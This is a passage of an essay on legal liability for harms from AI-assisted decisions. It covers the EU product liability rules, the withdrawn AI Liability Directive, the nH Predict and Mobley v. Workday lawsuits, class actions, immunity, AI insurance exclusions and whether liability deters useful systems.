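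However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the person did not use professionally. Purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone does not qualify, so the disabled woman cannot claim under the directive for the refused benefit, the interest on her debts or her late fees. She might claim for a psychological illness or the decline in her condition, but she would have to persuade a court that benefits software was unsafe in the directive's sense. The directive also applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so an agency or hospital that merely uses a system remains subject to national law.

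### Why the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of these gaps. It would have applied to fault-based claims against users of AI as well as vendors, and could have covered financial loss and discrimination where national law allowed compensation for them. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that this fault led to the AI's output.

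In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among the EU's institutions. Governments and businesses had questioned whether the proposal was needed alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. The Commission formally withdrew it later that year.

The directive would also have left a large gap. Its preamble excluded harm from a human decision when the AI only gave information or advice, on the reasoning that such harm is no harder to trace than any other human mistake. The research on automation bias and incomplete files suggests that it is harder to trace. The disabled woman's case might have fallen outside the directive because the caseworker signed the decision.

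People who suffer financial loss from a joint decision now depend mainly on national law, which differs between countries. Anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can also claim compensation, including for distress. But the claimant must show the breach, and an organisation can make a wrong decision without using data unlawfully.

### The suits over nH Predict

American patients are suing insurers under older laws. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action over nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used to predict how long patients would need care. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, also reports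 that Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool and Cigna faces one over a different system.

The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Many reports have called the 90% figure an error rate, although it covers only the refusals that patients appealed. If both figures also held for wrongful refusals, about one in 556 would be corrected, so the penalty multiplier would be about 556. A court is unlikely to impose a multiplier that large, so a case on behalf of everyone affected matters more here than a larger penalty for each successful appeal.

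In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the contract claims continue. Those claims depend on plan documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's. The plaintiffs' strongest remaining argument is therefore about who made the decisions, rather than whether they were right. An insurer could protect itself from a similar suit by changing its plan wording, without making its predictions more accurate.

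UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. It asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs, but the judge refused in September 2025. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories.

The case is still far from producing a payment. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence to support a class. UnitedHealth has sought to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The patients' lawyers reply in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) that the company missed the deadline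 by more than a year.

### Can a vendor answer as the employer's agent?

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable for decisions that its customers formally make. American discrimination law covers employers, including "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor.

The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected that argument at an early stage. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether people or software do the work. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged such delegation, partly by describing rejections that arrived in the middle of the night. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers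 for employers.

The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers do not know that it does. The employers lack the intent that the law requires for deliberate discrimination, so if the vendor is not their agent, nobody appears to be liable. If the vendor is treated as an agent, it can be held liable, and it is the party that could have avoided the harm most easily.

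In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring age discrimination claims together. Workday objected that employers use its recommendations in different ways. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that this was not decisive because, if the software puts older applicants at a disadvantage, they all compete on unequal terms, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations.

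The plaintiffs have since won some rulings and lost others. In June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software used gaps in employment as a sign of disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications. The same month, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Workday may therefore be able to withhold some of the best evidence about its product.

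On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that it "made none of the decisions" in dispute and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these applicants. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe being rejected or ignored in the same way by the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and by nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison is sound, it weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. The court has not ruled on this argument and will hear the motion on 9 March 2027.

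An employer can remain liable even if the vendor is made liable too. Under a Connecticut law in force since October, employers cannot defend against a discrimination claim on the grounds that they used an automated tool, as Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Small claims, class actions and immunity

Few lawyers would sue over a loss of 524. But if 20,000 people who each lost that amount brought a class action, their combined loss of 10.48 million could support a case costing 2 million and leave each with 424. A class action can also make an organisation pay for errors that nobody appealed, which brings the organisation's expected cost closer to the harm it causes.

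How people join a case affects whom it helps. An ordinary American class action for damages includes everyone in the class who does not opt out, even people who never recognised the error. Federal age discrimination claims, such as those in *Mobley*, include only people who opt in. Workday's customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, according to court filings that Sellers cites. Many people applied more than once and many were under 40, but the 15,000 who joined are clearly a small fraction of those who could have.

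Human involvement can also make a class action harder to bring. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. Applicants assessed by the same algorithm have a legal question in common, but the vendor can argue that thousands of recruiters each made their own decisions. Companies can also block many class actions by requiring customers or workers to take disputes to individual arbitration.

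Immunity can block even a strong claim. American judges cannot be sued for damages over their judicial decisions, however badly they used a risk score. Police officers are often protected unless they violated a clearly established right, and states are largely immune from damages claims in federal court. These rules protect officials from personal ruin and from harassment by disappointed litigants, but if the organisation is also immune, the injured person bears the loss.

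A state can protect its workers from liability and pay for their errors itself. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that people whom the state unemployment agency had falsely accused of fraud could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. They had sued in 2015, and the state settled for $20 million after the ruling.

### Insurance and its AI exclusions

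A judgment does little for injured people if the defendant cannot pay it. A vendor with 2 million in assets that owes 10 million can pay only a fifth of their losses. It also has little financial reason to guard against harm beyond its 2 million. Compulsory insurance could cover the unpaid losses. It could also give vendors more reason to prevent errors if premiums rose with their error rates, rather than being the same for careless and careful vendors.

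Some insurers are instead moving to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions to general business policies for harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes. A prediction tool such as nH Predict might fall outside Verisk's exclusions but within Berkley's. Even without an exclusion, general business policies would seldom pay for a wrongly refused benefit, because they mainly cover injury and property damage.

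A broad exclusion could also change how organisations explain joint errors. If a hospital's policy covers a doctor's negligence but not harm from AI, the hospital has a reason to attribute a missed diagnosis to the doctor, while the insurer has a reason to attribute it to the software. The doctor could take the blame because of the policy's wording, and the patient could wait longer for payment while the hospital and insurer dispute the cause.

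Specialist insurance for AI systems is available. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. These policies can give a vendor a reason to measure its system's errors, because an insurer needs those measurements to set a price.

### Does liability discourage useful systems?

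Vendors and insurers pass some of the cost of liability on to their customers. That is partly the purpose, since it spreads a loss that would otherwise stay with the injured person. Suppose a system saves an agency 10 per decision, and 0.2% of its decisions cause harm worth 4,000. The expected harm is 8 per decision, so an agency that paid for all of it would still gain 2. If the error rate were 0.3%, the expected harm would be 12, and the agency would rightly stop using the system.

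The objection is stronger when the organisation pays for a system's errors but does not gain from its benefits. Suppose a diagnostic AI prevents 50 wrong diagnoses a year and introduces 10 new ones. Patients receive 40 fewer wrong diagnoses, but the hospital may see only ten possible lawsuits, particularly if patients rarely sue over the mistakes that doctors make without AI. The hospital might reasonably decline to use the system. Applying the same standard to errors with and without AI would reduce this distortion, whereas a strict rule for AI alone would increase it.

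Liability has driven useful products off the market before. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough led two of its three American manufacturers to withdraw. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault compensation programme funded by a tax on each dose. People whose injuries are on the programme's list and appear within a set time do not have to prove that the vaccine caused them. A similar fund might suit a medical AI system that helps most patients but occasionally causes serious harm.

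Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether liability improves care. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared active-duty American soldiers, who cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, with other patients there, who can. Immunity from lawsuits reduced the intensity of hospital treatment by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. But *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after several states capped malpractice damages. Neither study involved AI.

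The argument that paying compensation deters errors is weakest for public agencies. Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that officials respond more to political pressure than to costs that taxpayers bear. Robodebt and Horizon both ended in large public payments, but the officials and managers responsible did not fund them. If compensation comes out of a fixed benefits budget, other claimants may lose services. An agency can still owe its victims redress, but legislators may need to attach other consequences to a high error rate to prevent further errors, such as suspending the system until an audit shows that it has improved.
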